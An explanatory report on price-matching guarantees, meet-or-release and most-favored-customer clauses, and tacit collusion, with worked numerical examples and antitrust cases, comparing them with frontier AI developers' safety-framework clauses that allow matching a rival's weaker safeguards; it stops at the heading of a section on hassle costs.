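# Price-matching guarantees and the matching of AI safeguards: how far the comparison holds

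## What are price-matching promises, and what resembles them in AI safety?

A price-matching guarantee is a seller's promise to charge a buyer no more than a rival charges for the same item. The American electronics chain Best Buy offers one, called the *Price Match Guarantee*, whose current terms took effect on January 16, 2026. A shopper who finds a product for less at a competitor that Best Buy recognizes can ask to pay that price. The brand, model number and color must all match, the competitor must have the item ready to ship or collect, and each customer gets one match per identical item. Best Buy will not match membership prices, coupons or clearance sales. It also excludes anything that a competitor has on sale between the Thursday before Thanksgiving and the Monday after it.

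A price-matching promise gives a lower price to the shopper who claims it, but economists have argued that such promises can keep prices high across a market, because a rival that cuts its price gains few customers if the store matches the cut at once. The rival may then decide not to cut, which leaves the store with no lower price to match.

Some companies that build advanced AI have written similar rules about safety. The rules let a company relax the protections around its own models if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protections. Critics expect such rules to lower standards. The economics of price matching suggests they might instead discourage companies from weakening protections first, since a company has less to gain from doing so if it knows its rivals will follow. Whether they would depends on how closely the two situations resemble each other.

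### Four kinds of promise

Shops make price-matching guarantees to the public. Long contracts between firms often have a meeting-competition clause instead, which requires the seller to match a rival's lower offer or, in the "meet-or-release" form, either match it or let the buyer purchase elsewhere. Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, reproduces a meet-or-release clause for antiknock compound, a gasoline additive. If another responsible manufacturer offers the buyer the same quality at a lower delivered cost, and the buyer shows satisfactory evidence in time, the seller must either supply at the lower cost or permit the buyer to purchase elsewhere. Without the option to release the buyer, the seller would have to meet every such offer. Salop adds that much of the analysis of these clauses applies directly to a shop's binding claim that it will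 not be undersold.

Price-matching and meet-or-release promises differ in timing, though. Schnitzer (1994), in *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses*, reserves "price-matching" for a promise that follows a competitor's current price instantaneously, and treats meet-or-release as insurance against a better price that turns up after the purchase. In practice, a store can offer both. Dell, for example, will match a qualifying retailer's lower price before a sale and refund the difference if the buyer finds the lower price within 30 days afterwards.

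With a price-beating guarantee, the seller goes further and promises to undercut the rival's lower price by a stated amount. The hardware chain Bunnings promises to beat a competitor's price on the same stocked item by 15%. *We'll beat it by 15%!* (Styles, 2025) describes this offer for New Zealand shoppers. People can disagree about what such a promise implies about a store's ordinary prices. New Zealand's Commerce Commission (2021) alleged that Bunnings' advertising gave a misleading impression that it had the lowest prices in the market, but the Auckland District Court dismissed the case.

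The most-favored-customer clause is easy to confuse with these promises because shops advertise it alongside them. Under this clause, the seller promises a buyer any lower price it gives to another buyer, regardless of what competitors charge. Dell, for example, also refunds the difference if the price on its own website falls within 30 days of a purchase. Salop calls this a "most-favored-nation" clause, a name common in legal writing. It affects a seller's incentives differently from price matching.

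An individual buyer has no reason to refuse any of these promises. Schnitzer points out that a buyer who holds one need not wait or shop around for a better price, but that buyers as a whole might be better off if the law restricted such clauses. Salop explains that each buyer benefits from holding the clause but doesn't take into account the harm done if sellers compete less as a result, since that harm falls mostly on others.

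### Why high prices are hard to keep

Undercutting means charging less than rivals in order to take their customers. It is the main threat to sellers who would all like prices to stay high, and Salop shows why with an example of two firms. He calls them Ethyl and DuPont, after companies in an American antitrust case, but he chose the numbers for illustration only. Each firm can set a high price or a low one:

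- If both charge the high price, each earns 100.
- If both charge the low price, each earns 70.
- If one charges the low price while the other stays high, the low-priced firm earns 140 and the other loses 10.

Both firms would rather earn 100 than 70. But if both charge the high price, Ethyl could earn 140 instead of 100 by cutting its price, until DuPont cut its price too. DuPont has the same incentive. If the firms choose only once, each does better with the low price whatever the other does, so both charge it and earn 70. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

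The outcome in which both firms charge the low price is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing its own choice alone. If Ethyl raised its price while DuPont kept its price low, Ethyl would go from a profit of 70 to a loss of 10. The outcome in which both charge the high price is not a Nash equilibrium, because either firm can gain 40 by cutting its price alone. A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily good for the participants.

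Real firms set prices repeatedly, which changes the calculation. Once DuPont notices Ethyl's cut, it will match it, since earning 70 is better than losing 10. From then on, Ethyl earns 70 instead of 100. The cut therefore brings Ethyl an extra 40 in each period before DuPont responds and costs it 30 in each period after. Ethyl's total gain or loss depends heavily on the matching lag, the time between a rival's cut and the response to it, and a long lag makes the cut profitable.

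Raising prices is also difficult. If both firms are charging the low price and Ethyl raises its price first, Ethyl loses 10 until DuPont follows. DuPont earns 140 in the meantime, so it has good reason to delay.

Sellers who explicitly agree to fix prices generally break the law. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without such an agreement. They have to settle on a price, and hold to it as costs and demand change, using only indirect signals. Salop mentions newspaper interviews and trade association meetings as the usual channels for these signals. Tacit collusion often fails, even in industries with few firms and no prospect of new ones.

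A facilitating practice is a business practice that makes collusive prices easier to reach or keep. Some facilitating practices spread information. If firms announce price changes in advance, for example, rivals can match them sooner. Others change the payoffs. In Salop's purest example, each firm signs a contract with an outside party, agreeing to pay a penalty of 50 whenever it charges less than the high price and its rival does not match. Undercutting then earns a firm 90 (140 minus the penalty), which is less than the 100 it earns by keeping the high price. The high price becomes a Nash equilibrium, though the low price remains one too. No seller would sign such a suspicious contract, but Salop claims that ordinary promises to customers can have the same effect.

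Salop also notes that the economic effect of a facilitating practice does not depend on why the firms adopted it. The incentives are the same whether they meant to prop up prices or had other reasons (though a court may care about the difference). The comparison with AI therefore does not require assuming that a developer wrote its rules with a rival's incentives in mind.

### Safeguards and safety frameworks

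Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Safeguards are the measures they take against misuse, theft or harmful behavior of their models. These include filters that block requests for help with a biological weapon, security controls that stop outsiders from copying the model, and systems that monitor what the model does when it runs code or uses the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (confining it to an isolated computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

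These measures take money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, with wide variation between tasks. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. A developer that skipped such steps could use the computing power for something else and might release its next model sooner. That saving is the closest parallel in AI safety to the temptation in Salop's example.

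A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards its models need at which level of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have voluntarily published frameworks since 2023, most of which focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) count thirteen organizations that had a framework by October 2025.

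The typical framework sets thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" capability in a risk area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. These thresholds can constrain a company in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and applied its strictest security rules to work on them. It is far less settled how much protection a given threshold requires. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for deciding which measures a given capability requires.

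### Matching downward and matching upward

Developers can strengthen or weaken their safeguards in response to a rival's. Downward matching means weakening them because the rival's are weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to several conditions. One condition is that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, so even full use of the clause would not lower them to the rival's level. Williams and colleagues found that six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the idea behind such clauses.

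Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. When the baseline is the risk that competitors' models already pose, a developer can reason that its own strict safeguards protect nobody from a terrorist who can use a competitor's unguarded model instead. Williams and colleagues doubt that this reasoning often holds, partly because a developer can rarely be sure how capable or well protected a competitor's model is.

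Upward matching means strengthening one's safeguards because rivals' are stronger. For example, under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, Anthropic will make a significant effort to meet or exceed a competitor's standard if it has strong evidence that the competitor's measure reduces the risks Anthropic prioritizes significantly better than its own equivalent does, and if it could adopt that measure at comparable or lower cost. Anthropic does not promise to hold back a model in the meantime.

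Retail has little that resembles this second kind. No shop advertises that it will raise its prices when a competitor does. Salop's paper does include one upward-matching contract, in which a natural gas buyer agrees to pay its supplier more if any gas purchaser pays another seller a higher price under comparable conditions. He leaves the analysis of that clause to the reader. Downward matching is much more like a price-matching guarantee, and the comparison is based on that similarity.

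### The comparison, term by term

| In a market for goods | In the development of frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Sellers | Frontier AI developers |
| Price | Level of safeguards |
| High price | Strong safeguards |
| Undercutting: a lower price, to take rivals' customers | Weakening safeguards, to save money, release sooner or attract users |
| Price-matching guarantee | A clause that allows downward matching |
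| Matching lag: the time between a rival's price cut and the response | The time between a rival's weakening of its safeguards and the response |
| Tacit collusion: prices stay high without an explicit agreement | Safeguards stay strong without an explicit agreement |
| Buyers, who lose when prices stay high | The public, which gains when safeguards stay strong |

As the last row shows, a guarantee that keeps prices up does harm, whereas a clause that kept safeguards up would benefit the public. The two cases also differ in who is affected. High prices hurt a shop's own customers, but an AI developer's safeguards protect a public much larger than its customer base, and some of its customers may prefer a model that refuses less.

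The right-hand column of the table suggests the hypothesis that the clauses keep safeguards stronger than they would otherwise be, because each developer has less to gain from weakening its own safeguards if others may match the change. The table doesn't prove this hypothesis. Salop and Schnitzer were writing about prices, and no published work seems to develop the comparison. For Salop's numbers to carry over, two developers would have to be better off when both have strong safeguards than when both have weak ones, as 100 is better than 70. A developer would also have to profit from weakening its safeguards alone, and lose that profit once the other followed. Each of these conditions could turn out to be false.

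People who have studied the clauses mostly fear the reverse. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could set off a rapid downward shift as others lower their safeguards to keep up, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also warns of a collective weakening of standards. These warnings conflict with the pricing theory less than they seem to, because a price-matching guarantee also spreads a price cut through the market once a seller makes one. The theory is about the earlier decision whether to cut at all, made by a seller who foresees the response. The hypothesis depends on whether AI developers face the same decision.

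## How can a promise to match low prices keep prices high?

In 1982, the American antitrust scholars Steven Salop and George Hay explained how ordinary business practices could help firms keep prices up without an agreement. Hay wrote about oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. Salop used the example of Ethyl and DuPont to show how a promise to meet competition affects each firm's profits.

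Suppose both firms promise to match any lower offer, with no option to release the buyer instead. Their customers then always pay the same price, so neither firm can earn the 140 that made undercutting tempting. If one firm cut its price, each firm's earnings would fall from 100 to 70.

The clause also makes the high price easier to reach. A firm that raises its price first keeps its customers, because they automatically pay the rival's lower price until the rival raises its own. The rival therefore gains nothing by waiting. Salop notes that the rival has become a price leader, because whatever it charges applies at both firms, and it earns most by choosing the high price.

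### A worked example

Salop's firms have only two prices to choose from. In a less restricted example, two stores, Ash and Birch, can set any price for the same good, which costs each of them $20 a unit. The number of units buyers want is 100 minus the price in dollars, so they buy 40 units at $60 and 41 at $59. Buyers know both prices and go to the cheaper store, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

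At a price of *p*, the stores' combined profit is (*p* − 20) × (100 − *p*). This is highest at $60, the price a monopolist would charge, where the stores earn $1,600 between them, or $800 each. If Ash then cuts its price to $59, the result depends on who has promised to match:

| Who offers a guarantee | Ash's profit after its cut | Birch's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither store | $1,599 | $0 |
| Only Ash | $1,599 | $0 |
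| Only Birch | $799.50 | $799.50 |
| Both stores | $799.50 | $799.50 |

If Ash cuts its price to $59 and Birch has no guarantee, Ash takes the whole market and nearly doubles its profit. Birch would do best to undercut Ash in turn, and the stores would keep undercutting each other until the price was close to $20. If Birch does have a guarantee, its customers stay and pay $59. Ash sells 20.5 units at a margin of $39 each and earns 50 cents less than before the cut.

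The fifty-cent penalty is very small because the stores' combined profit changes little near its peak. The guarantee deters a small price cut by removing the gain from it, and hardly punishes the store that makes the cut. The result therefore depends heavily on how buyers divide between the stores. If Ash's cut brought it 21 of the 41 sales instead of 20.5, it would earn $819 and gain from the cut.

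*The Welfare Losses From Price Matching Policies* (Edlin and Emch, 1997) assumes that buyers can claim a match at no cost and that they divide evenly among the stores offering the lowest price or a match. It notes that Salop and others had assumed the same. In practice, claiming a match takes many shoppers time and trouble, known as a hassle cost, and some of them would go to Ash instead.

### Which price will the stores charge?

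If both stores have guarantees, buyers pay the lower of the two posted prices wherever they shop. Suppose both stores post $35, which earns them $487.50 each. Ash can't gain by posting a lower price, because Birch would match it and both would earn less. Posting a higher price wouldn't help either, because Ash would still have to sell at Birch's $35 under its guarantee. Both stores posting $35 is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

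The same reasoning applies to every common price from $20 to $60. It even applies below $20 if neither store can withdraw its guarantee, since a store that raised its price would still have to match the other's. It fails above $60, where either store could gain by cutting its price to $60. So the guarantees make the monopoly price of $60 possible, but they don't rule out the competitive price of $20.

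To predict the monopoly price, economists need a further argument. Compare what happens to Ash if it posts $60 with what happens if it posts $35:

- If Birch posts $35 or less, Ash sells at Birch's price either way and earns the same.
- If Birch posts more than $35, Ash earns more by posting $60. Buyers then pay $60 or Birch's price, whichever is lower, and either is more profitable than $35.

Posting $60 is therefore never worse than posting $35 or any other price, and is sometimes better. This is why Schnitzer describes the monopoly price as a weakly dominant strategy.

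This argument is weaker than it may look, because if Ash is certain that Birch will post $35, Ash has no reason to prefer $60, and the two stores could stay at $35 out of habit. But Salop's point about price leadership gives Ash a reason to try $60, since it can do so without losing a sale. Birch would then see that only its own price was keeping profits down, and that it could raise its profit from $487.50 to $800 by posting $60 too. Without guarantees, Ash would lose all its customers if it raised its price to $60 first.

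A larger problem is that the argument works only if Ash does exactly as well when Birch undercuts it as it would have done by posting Birch's price. If even a few buyers go to Birch because they don't want to claim a match from Ash, Ash loses sales by posting $60. The argument is therefore much more convincing for guarantees that require no effort from buyers. Edlin and Emch mention one from Tweeter, a New England electronics chain that checked other stores' prices after a purchase and sent refunds.

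### When only one seller makes the promise

A guarantee discourages rivals from cutting their prices, but not the store that offers it. If only Ash has one, Birch gains nothing by cutting from $60 to $59, but Ash can still earn $1,599 by doing so. Birch has to expect this, so the price falls toward $20, as it would without any guarantee. Schnitzer concludes that promises to match current prices help sellers collude only if all of them make the promise. In this example, Birch has good reason to add its own guarantee, because it earns nothing at $20 and two guarantees could support any price up to $60.

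Schnitzer finds that a promise to refund the difference if a competitor's price falls after the sale can keep prices high even if only one seller makes it. The promise gives the other seller a way to punish that seller for cutting its price first. Suppose Ash makes this promise, cuts its price to $59 and sells 41 units. If Birch then posts $20 in the next period, Ash must refund $39 to each customer, which wipes out its entire profit of $1,599.

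In Schnitzer's model, which has two sellers and a fixed number of periods, one such promise can sustain the monopoly price for most of that time. The sellers still compete at the end, when no later period remains for punishment. The result also requires buyers who are unwilling to wait long for a better price.

Sellers also learn of rivals' offers through the meet-or-release clauses that Salop describes in long contracts between firms. A buyer who finds a lower price must tell its current supplier about the offer before switching, so the supplier learns of a secret discount in time to keep the sale. This removes the matching lag and lets the supplier match the discount only for the customers who received the offer.

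The supplier can still release the buyer. It might do so if the rival's price is below the supplier's own cost, or if it suspects the buyer is bluffing with an offer for inferior goods. Without the release option, the supplier would sometimes have to sell at a loss. Salop suggests a supplier that mainly wants to deter discounts may accept those losses, because rivals will know it has to match.

However, meet-or-release clauses don't necessarily support the full monopoly price. In the earlier example, Ash and Birch shared the extra sales that a lower price brought in. Suppose instead that the clause lets Birch keep its existing 20 units, while any new sales go to Ash. If Ash cuts its price from $60 to $59, it sells 21 units and earns $819. It does better still by cutting to $50, selling 30 units and earning $900.

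Holt and Scheffman (1985), in *The Effects of Advance Notice and Best-Price Policies*, find a general limit of this kind. They study contracts that combine meet-or-release with a most-favored-customer clause, which requires a seller to give any discount to all its buyers. Sellers with these contracts still gain by cutting any price above the Cournot price, the price that would result if each firm chose how much to produce and the market then set the price. For Ash and Birch, the Cournot price is about $46.67, well below the monopoly price but more than twice the competitive price.

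### Formal models

Economists soon built formal models of the argument. Edlin and Emch cite Belton's *A model of duopoly and meeting or beating competition* (1987) and Doyle (1988) among the papers arguing that price-matching policies raise equilibrium prices.

Suppose Birch promises to match posted prices only. Ash could undercut Birch by leaving its own posted price at $60 but promising to beat any competitor's price, so that its customers pay less. Birch's guarantee would not apply, because Ash's posted price hasn't changed. As Edlin and Emch explain, Doyle finds that monopoly pricing returns if sellers can match or beat the final prices that buyers pay as well as the posted ones. Whether a guarantee deters a rival can therefore depend on its wording.

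Schnitzer groups Logan and Lutter's (1989) model of price matching with Doyle's as one of complete information, in which no one is uncertain about the relevant features of the market. Other economists have studied markets where some buyers know less about prices than others. In such markets, a store can use a guarantee to charge informed buyers less than uninformed ones, so it may have a reason to offer one besides deterring rivals.

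The argument also holds with more than two sellers. If ten stores shared the example market at $60, each would earn $160. If one store alone cut its price to $59, it would earn $1,599, almost ten times as much, which is why tacit collusion usually becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. If all ten stores had guarantees, the store would earn $159.90 after the same cut, so cutting still wouldn't pay.

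Edlin and Emch extend this reasoning to a market that any firm can enter by paying the fixed cost of a plant. They show that, in one equilibrium, every firm that enters posts the same high price and promises to match lower ones. Each new firm reduces the others' sales, and firms keep entering until the cost of the plants has used up the profits, while buyers still pay the high price. Edlin and Emch don't expect the full effect in real markets. Firms that can't win customers with lower prices might compete on quality, or offer discounts in a form that rivals can't match.

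### Following a rival without a promise

Sellers can also match each other's price cuts without having promised to. The economist Edward Chamberlin argued in 1929 that when there are only a few sellers, each should realize that its rivals will respond to a price cut that takes their business. A seller that expects this may decide not to cut. According to *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*, a study of later legal debates, Chamberlin concluded that under certain plausible conditions such sellers will independently charge the monopoly price. Farrell (2023), in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, claims more cautiously that a seller has less incentive to cut its price if it expects rivals to follow.

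*Horizontal Agreements* (Hay, 2006) describes two gas stations across the street from each other, with no others for miles around. Both charge $1, though they would earn the most together at $2. One station posts $2 and watches the other's sign. If the other doesn't follow, the first can quickly go back to $1. It loses few sales in the meantime, since drivers can't easily store gasoline. The second station knows that it would gain little by holding out, and that the price would soon return to $1. Both can therefore end up at $2 without any agreement or guarantee. Hay's 1982 article called this situation "pure oligopoly".

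The gas stations can keep prices high because each can see the other's price and respond at once. Hay notes that coordination becomes much harder if sellers learn of each other's prices only after several weeks, or if customers place a few large orders instead of many small ones. In either case, a seller can win a lot of business before anyone reacts.

A delay in matching can make a price cut profitable, as the example of Ash and Birch shows. Suppose neither store has a guarantee, the profits in the example are monthly, and Birch takes a month to respond to a price cut. If Ash cuts to $59, it earns an extra $799 in the first month. If Birch then matches the cut and both stay at $59, Ash earns 50 cents a month less than it would have at $60. Those losses would take more than 130 years to cancel out the gain. A guarantee from Birch would have prevented the gain.

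Birch could respond more harshly. If it dropped its price to $20, Ash would earn $800 a month less than by staying at $60, enough to cancel out the gain in one month. So when responses are slow, sellers may need to threaten a price war to deter small cuts. But a price war would cost Birch as much as Ash, so Ash may doubt that Birch would start one.

A seller may not find it worthwhile even to match a rival's price cut. Salop gives the case of a discount offered to a few customers who bring the original seller little profit, and whom it may prefer to lose. If the seller has given those customers a binding guarantee, it no longer has that choice, because they have a financial reason to claim the lower price and a court can enforce the promise.

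Salop makes a similar point about established firms that threaten to slash their prices if a new competitor enters the market. The newcomer may not believe the threat, since the established firm would often earn more by tolerating the competition. Contracts that oblige the firm to match the newcomer's prices make the threat credible.

In this respect, OpenAI's policy on rivals' safeguards is more like the gas stations' freedom to follow each other than like a price-matching guarantee. OpenAI has said that it *may* adjust its requirements, so it is free not to. The policy also gives customers no right to weaker safeguards, whereas a guarantee gives shoppers a right to a lower price. A rival thinking of weakening its own safeguards would have to guess whether and how soon OpenAI would respond.

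## How does a most-favored-customer clause discourage price cuts?

A most-favored-customer clause makes price cuts expensive for the seller that offers it, whereas a price-matching guarantee takes away a rival's reason to cut its price. Suppose a seller has promised 50 customers any lower price that it gives to someone else. It could win one more customer by taking $10 off, but it would then owe the original 50 a total of $500. Rivals who know about the promise can expect the seller to keep its price up, and may charge more themselves.

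Salop separates two forms of the clause. A retroactive clause, like Dell's, protects people who have already bought. A price cut then costs the seller the amount of the cut multiplied by the number of earlier purchases covered by the clause. The seller pays this even if its rivals match the cut, or if it has an innocent reason to lower its price, such as a fall in its costs.

A contemporaneous clause covers only current customers, typically firms that buy industrial supplies repeatedly under a long contract. The seller can lower its price for everyone without owing refunds on past purchases, but it can't charge a few customers less than the others. These clauses matter most where sellers compete through selective discounts, which rivals find harder to detect than a general price cut.

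### When one seller makes the promise

Cooper (1986), in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*, showed that a retroactive clause, unlike a price-matching guarantee, can work even if only one of two sellers offers it. Both sellers then charge and earn more, so at least one has reason to adopt the clause.

For example, suppose two sellers, Elm and Fir, make similar but not identical products at no cost per unit. Each sells 100 units, minus two for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price, so a price cut attracts some but not all of the rival's customers. Elm earns the most by charging $25 plus a quarter of Fir's price, and Fir earns the most by doing the same with Elm's price. If both follow this rule, they each charge $33.33.

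Now suppose Elm has already sold some units at $35.71 and promised those customers a refund if its price falls. Fir's best response is to charge $33.93:

| | Elm's price | Fir's price | Elm's profit | Fir's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | $33.33 | $33.33 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| Clause holds Elm's price | $35.71 | $33.93 | $2,232 | $2,302 |
| Jointly best prices | $50 | $50 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

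Without the clause, Fir could not count on Elm to stay at $35.71. If Fir charged $33.93, Elm could earn about $10 more by cutting its price to $33.48. Fir would then want to cut its own price slightly, and both prices would gradually return to $33.33. With the clause, the same cut would require Elm to refund $2.23 on each of the 62.5 units it had sold, or about $140, so Elm is better off keeping its price at $35.71.

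The clause raises Fir's profit by $80 and Elm's by only $10, because Fir benefits from Elm's higher price while charging less and taking some of Elm's customers. The rival also gains much more in Salop's illustration of Cooper's result, where its profit rises from 70 to 130 while that of the firm with the clause rises from 70 to 80. Each seller would therefore prefer the other to make the promise. If running the refund scheme cost Elm more than $10, it would not offer the clause.

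One clause also brings prices only a little closer to the $50 that would suit both sellers best. If Elm used its clause to hold its price at $40, Fir would charge $35 and Elm would earn $2,200, less than with no clause. A second clause may not help either. Schnitzer cites Neilson and Winter (1993), who show that for some patterns of demand there may be no equilibrium in which both sellers adopt a clause.

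The counterpart in AI safety would be a commitment that penalized a developer for weakening its own safeguards, whatever its rivals did.

### Durable goods and new customers

Schnitzer finds the clause much weaker when sellers offer identical durable goods, such as a particular model of refrigerator. Each customer buys only once, so a seller that lowers its price later is competing for people who haven't yet bought.

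In the earlier example, Ash and Birch sell goods that cost them $20 a unit, and buyers want 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price. Suppose both stores offer retroactive clauses and charge the Cournot price of $46.67, so that each sells 26.67 units. If Ash then cuts its price by $1, it earns $25.67 on one more unit but owes its earlier customers $26.67 in refunds, so it loses $1. At the monopoly price of $60, each store would sell only 20 units. Ash would then gain from a $1 cut, because it would earn $39 on the extra unit and refund only $20. The clauses can therefore hold prices at the Cournot level but no higher.

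Both stores need the clause for this to work. If Ash didn't have one, it would owe no refunds, so it would always cut its price to sell to the remaining buyers. People would foresee the cut and put off buying.

The clauses also fail if new customers keep arriving. Suppose as many people enter the market in the second period as in the first. If both stores stay at $46.67, Ash earns about $711 from the newcomers. If it undercuts Birch by $1, it earns about $1,395 from them and owes only $27 in refunds. Birch has the same incentive, so the price falls to cost. Customers in the first period expect this and wait, so neither store makes a profit.

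Meet-or-release clauses don't have this weakness, because the threat of forced refunds still deters price cuts when new customers arrive. Schnitzer therefore considers them the greater threat to competition in shops that sell durable goods. Her results suggest that the most-favored-customer clause discourages price cuts more effectively where sales come from a fixed group of buyers who order well in advance, as electric utilities do when they order generators.

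### General Electric and Westinghouse

The US Justice Department alleged that General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse had used most-favored-customer clauses to coordinate the prices of large turbine-generators, the machines that turn steam into electricity in power stations. Manufacturers built them to order and delivered them many months later, so a utility had reason to worry that the price would fall while it waited. Salop reproduces a clause for such a sale that entitles the buyer to any lower price the seller offers anyone else for a comparable generator before delivery. A manufacturer with ten such orders undelivered would have to cut the price of all ten to win an eleventh with a discount.

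The industry had fixed prices by explicit agreement before. During the 1950s, more than 30 makers of electrical equipment conspired over the prices they charged utilities in 20 product lines, including turbine-generators. The Justice Department investigated after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, complained of identical sealed bids. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania then entered a consent judgment in *United States v. General Electric Company* (1962) that prohibited GE, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers from submitting collusive bids and exchanging price information.

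These were the three largest American makers of steam turbine-generators, according to *Ohio Valley Electric Corp. v. General Electric Co.* (1965), a federal court ruling in a suit over the conspiracy. Allis-Chalmers left the business on January 1, 1963, leaving only the other two. The pricing system that the Justice Department later attacked apparently began within months, since the eventual court order covers price books in effect from May 20, 1963.

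That order came on September 19, 1977, when GE agreed to modify the 1962 judgment. The terms entered by the U.S. District Court, E.D. Pennsylvania, in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1977) barred GE from offering "price protection". This meant any agreement that would retroactively reduce a customer's price, or otherwise penalize GE, because a later customer got a better deal. Westinghouse accepted identical terms the same day in *United States v. Westinghouse Electric Corp* (1977).

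The order also restricted how each company could learn the other's prices. GE had to draw up new price books from its own costs and keep them inside the company. It could not quote a generator's price as a multiple of a listed price, which would let anyone with the price book work out many prices from a single number. It also could not keep Westinghouse's price lists. If a customer agreed, GE could look at a Westinghouse bid to check what the customer had said about it, and GE could still change its own price in response to competition. The ban on price protection lapsed after 15 years.

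The case is weaker evidence than its reputation in economics might suggest. GE settled without a trial and without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the clauses had raised prices. Even if prices were too high, the price books could have been responsible, since they would have helped each company follow the other with or without a promise to customers. (The Federal Trade Commission did litigate over most-favored-customer clauses in its case against Ethyl.)

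### Discounts for selected customers

Contemporaneous clauses have a different problem, because sellers may not want to adopt them. Salop gives an example in which Ethyl and DuPont can each offer selective discounts, and in which a firm with a clause can't:

| Who has a clause | Ethyl's profit | DuPont's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 85 | 85 |
| Only Ethyl | 80 | 130 |
| Both firms | 100 | 100 |

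If only Ethyl has a most-favored-customer clause, DuPont can offer discounts to a few of Ethyl's customers. The clause requires Ethyl to give every customer its lowest price, so it could match those discounts only by cutting its price for everyone. That would reduce its profit from 80 to 60, so Ethyl accepts losing those customers.

Both firms would earn more with two clauses than with none, but neither has reason to adopt one. Ethyl loses 5 by adopting a clause if DuPont has none, and 30 if DuPont already has one. This is another prisoner's dilemma, over clauses instead of prices. In *Equilibrium Incentives for Most-Favored Customer Clauses in Oligopolistic Industries*, Besanko and Lyon (1993) model firms that choose whether to adopt a contemporaneous clause before they set prices. They find that refusing can be the best choice whatever the other firms do, and suggest that contemporaneous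 clauses do less to support high prices than retroactive ones.

A powerful buyer that insists on the clause can help sellers avoid price cuts. Baker (1996) explains in a speech on antitrust enforcement that the clause entitles a buyer to any discount a better-informed buyer negotiates, but sellers may then stop granting such discounts.

Baker cites an old criminal case over polio vaccine, in which the government was the largest purchaser and demanded most-favored-customer treatment. Industry witnesses testified that they were reluctant to give anyone a discount because they would also have had to give it to the federal government and to states with similar clauses. The court refused to treat the manufacturers' uniformly high prices as evidence of a conspiracy.

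Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, provides better evidence. A rule adopted in 1991 entitled it to the largest discount a drug manufacturer gave any commercial buyer. Scott Morton (1997) found in *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* that after the rule took effect, prices rose an average of 4% for branded drugs that competed with generic versions, but did not rise significantly for branded drugs still protected by patents.

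The prices of generic drugs are more informative about the theory than brand prices, since a brand might charge more simply because discounts had become costly, even if no competitor reacted. Scott Morton also found that generic manufacturers raised their prices by more in markets with fewer competitors. One would expect this if they were responding to a brand that had become less willing to cut its price, as Fir responds to Elm.

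Medicaid is also entitled to a minimum discount, and the Affordable Care Act loosened the rule in 2010 by increasing that minimum. If the minimum is 20%, for instance, a manufacturer can give a private insurer 15% off without owing Medicaid anything more, so a higher minimum leaves more room for discounts to other buyers. *Profiting from Most-Favored-Customer Procurement Rules* (Feng, Hwang and Maini, 2023) used a difference-in-difference design, which compares changes over time between groups that a reform affected differently. It found that the increase lowered drug spending outside Medicaid by 2.5%.

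Feng and colleagues estimate that abolishing the clause would have reduced that spending by a further 3.5% in 2010, though Medicaid would probably have paid more. They base this estimate on drugs for which the reform had changed incentives as much as abolition would have. They explain the clause's effect through bargaining between manufacturers and buyers, so the savings don't show how much of that effect came from rivals' reactions.

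### Another purpose in natural-gas contracts

Firms can also have a good reason to use these clauses that is unrelated to collusion. In the American natural-gas industry, the promise often came from the buyer, a pipeline company that agreed to pay a well owner as much as it paid other suppliers. Baker explains that once a well owner has drilled, it may depend on a single pipeline to take its gas, and the pipeline could exploit that if the two had to renegotiate the price every year. A fixed price would avoid the problem but wouldn't adjust to changes in demand. The clause lets the price change while protecting the well owner from being singled out for a lower price.

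Crocker and Lyon (1994), in *What do Facilitating Practices Facilitate?*, used data on long-term gas contracts to test whether the clause served to adjust prices efficiently or to support tacit collusion. They looked at which contracts included the clause, the regions within which it required equal treatment, and how closely it resembled other terms for adjusting prices. They concluded that the evidence strongly supported the efficient-adjustment explanation. Hubbard and Weiner, in *Efficient Contracting and Market Power*, reached a similar conclusion from gas contracts of the 1950s, even though each local market had few pipelines and producers.

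These studies mainly explain why firms used the clauses, not how the clauses affected competition. Even if a pipeline had promised equal treatment to protect its existing suppliers, it would still have had a reason not to offer a new supplier more, because it would then have had to pay the others more too.

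## Under what conditions does price matching fail to keep prices high?

Ash and Birch can hold their price at $60 because, if one of them cuts it, a buyer can get the same deal at either store. This requires the guarantee to work perfectly and the buyers and stores to fit the theory's assumptions. Economists have relaxed these assumptions one at a time, and in several cases the high price disappears.

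### Hassle costs

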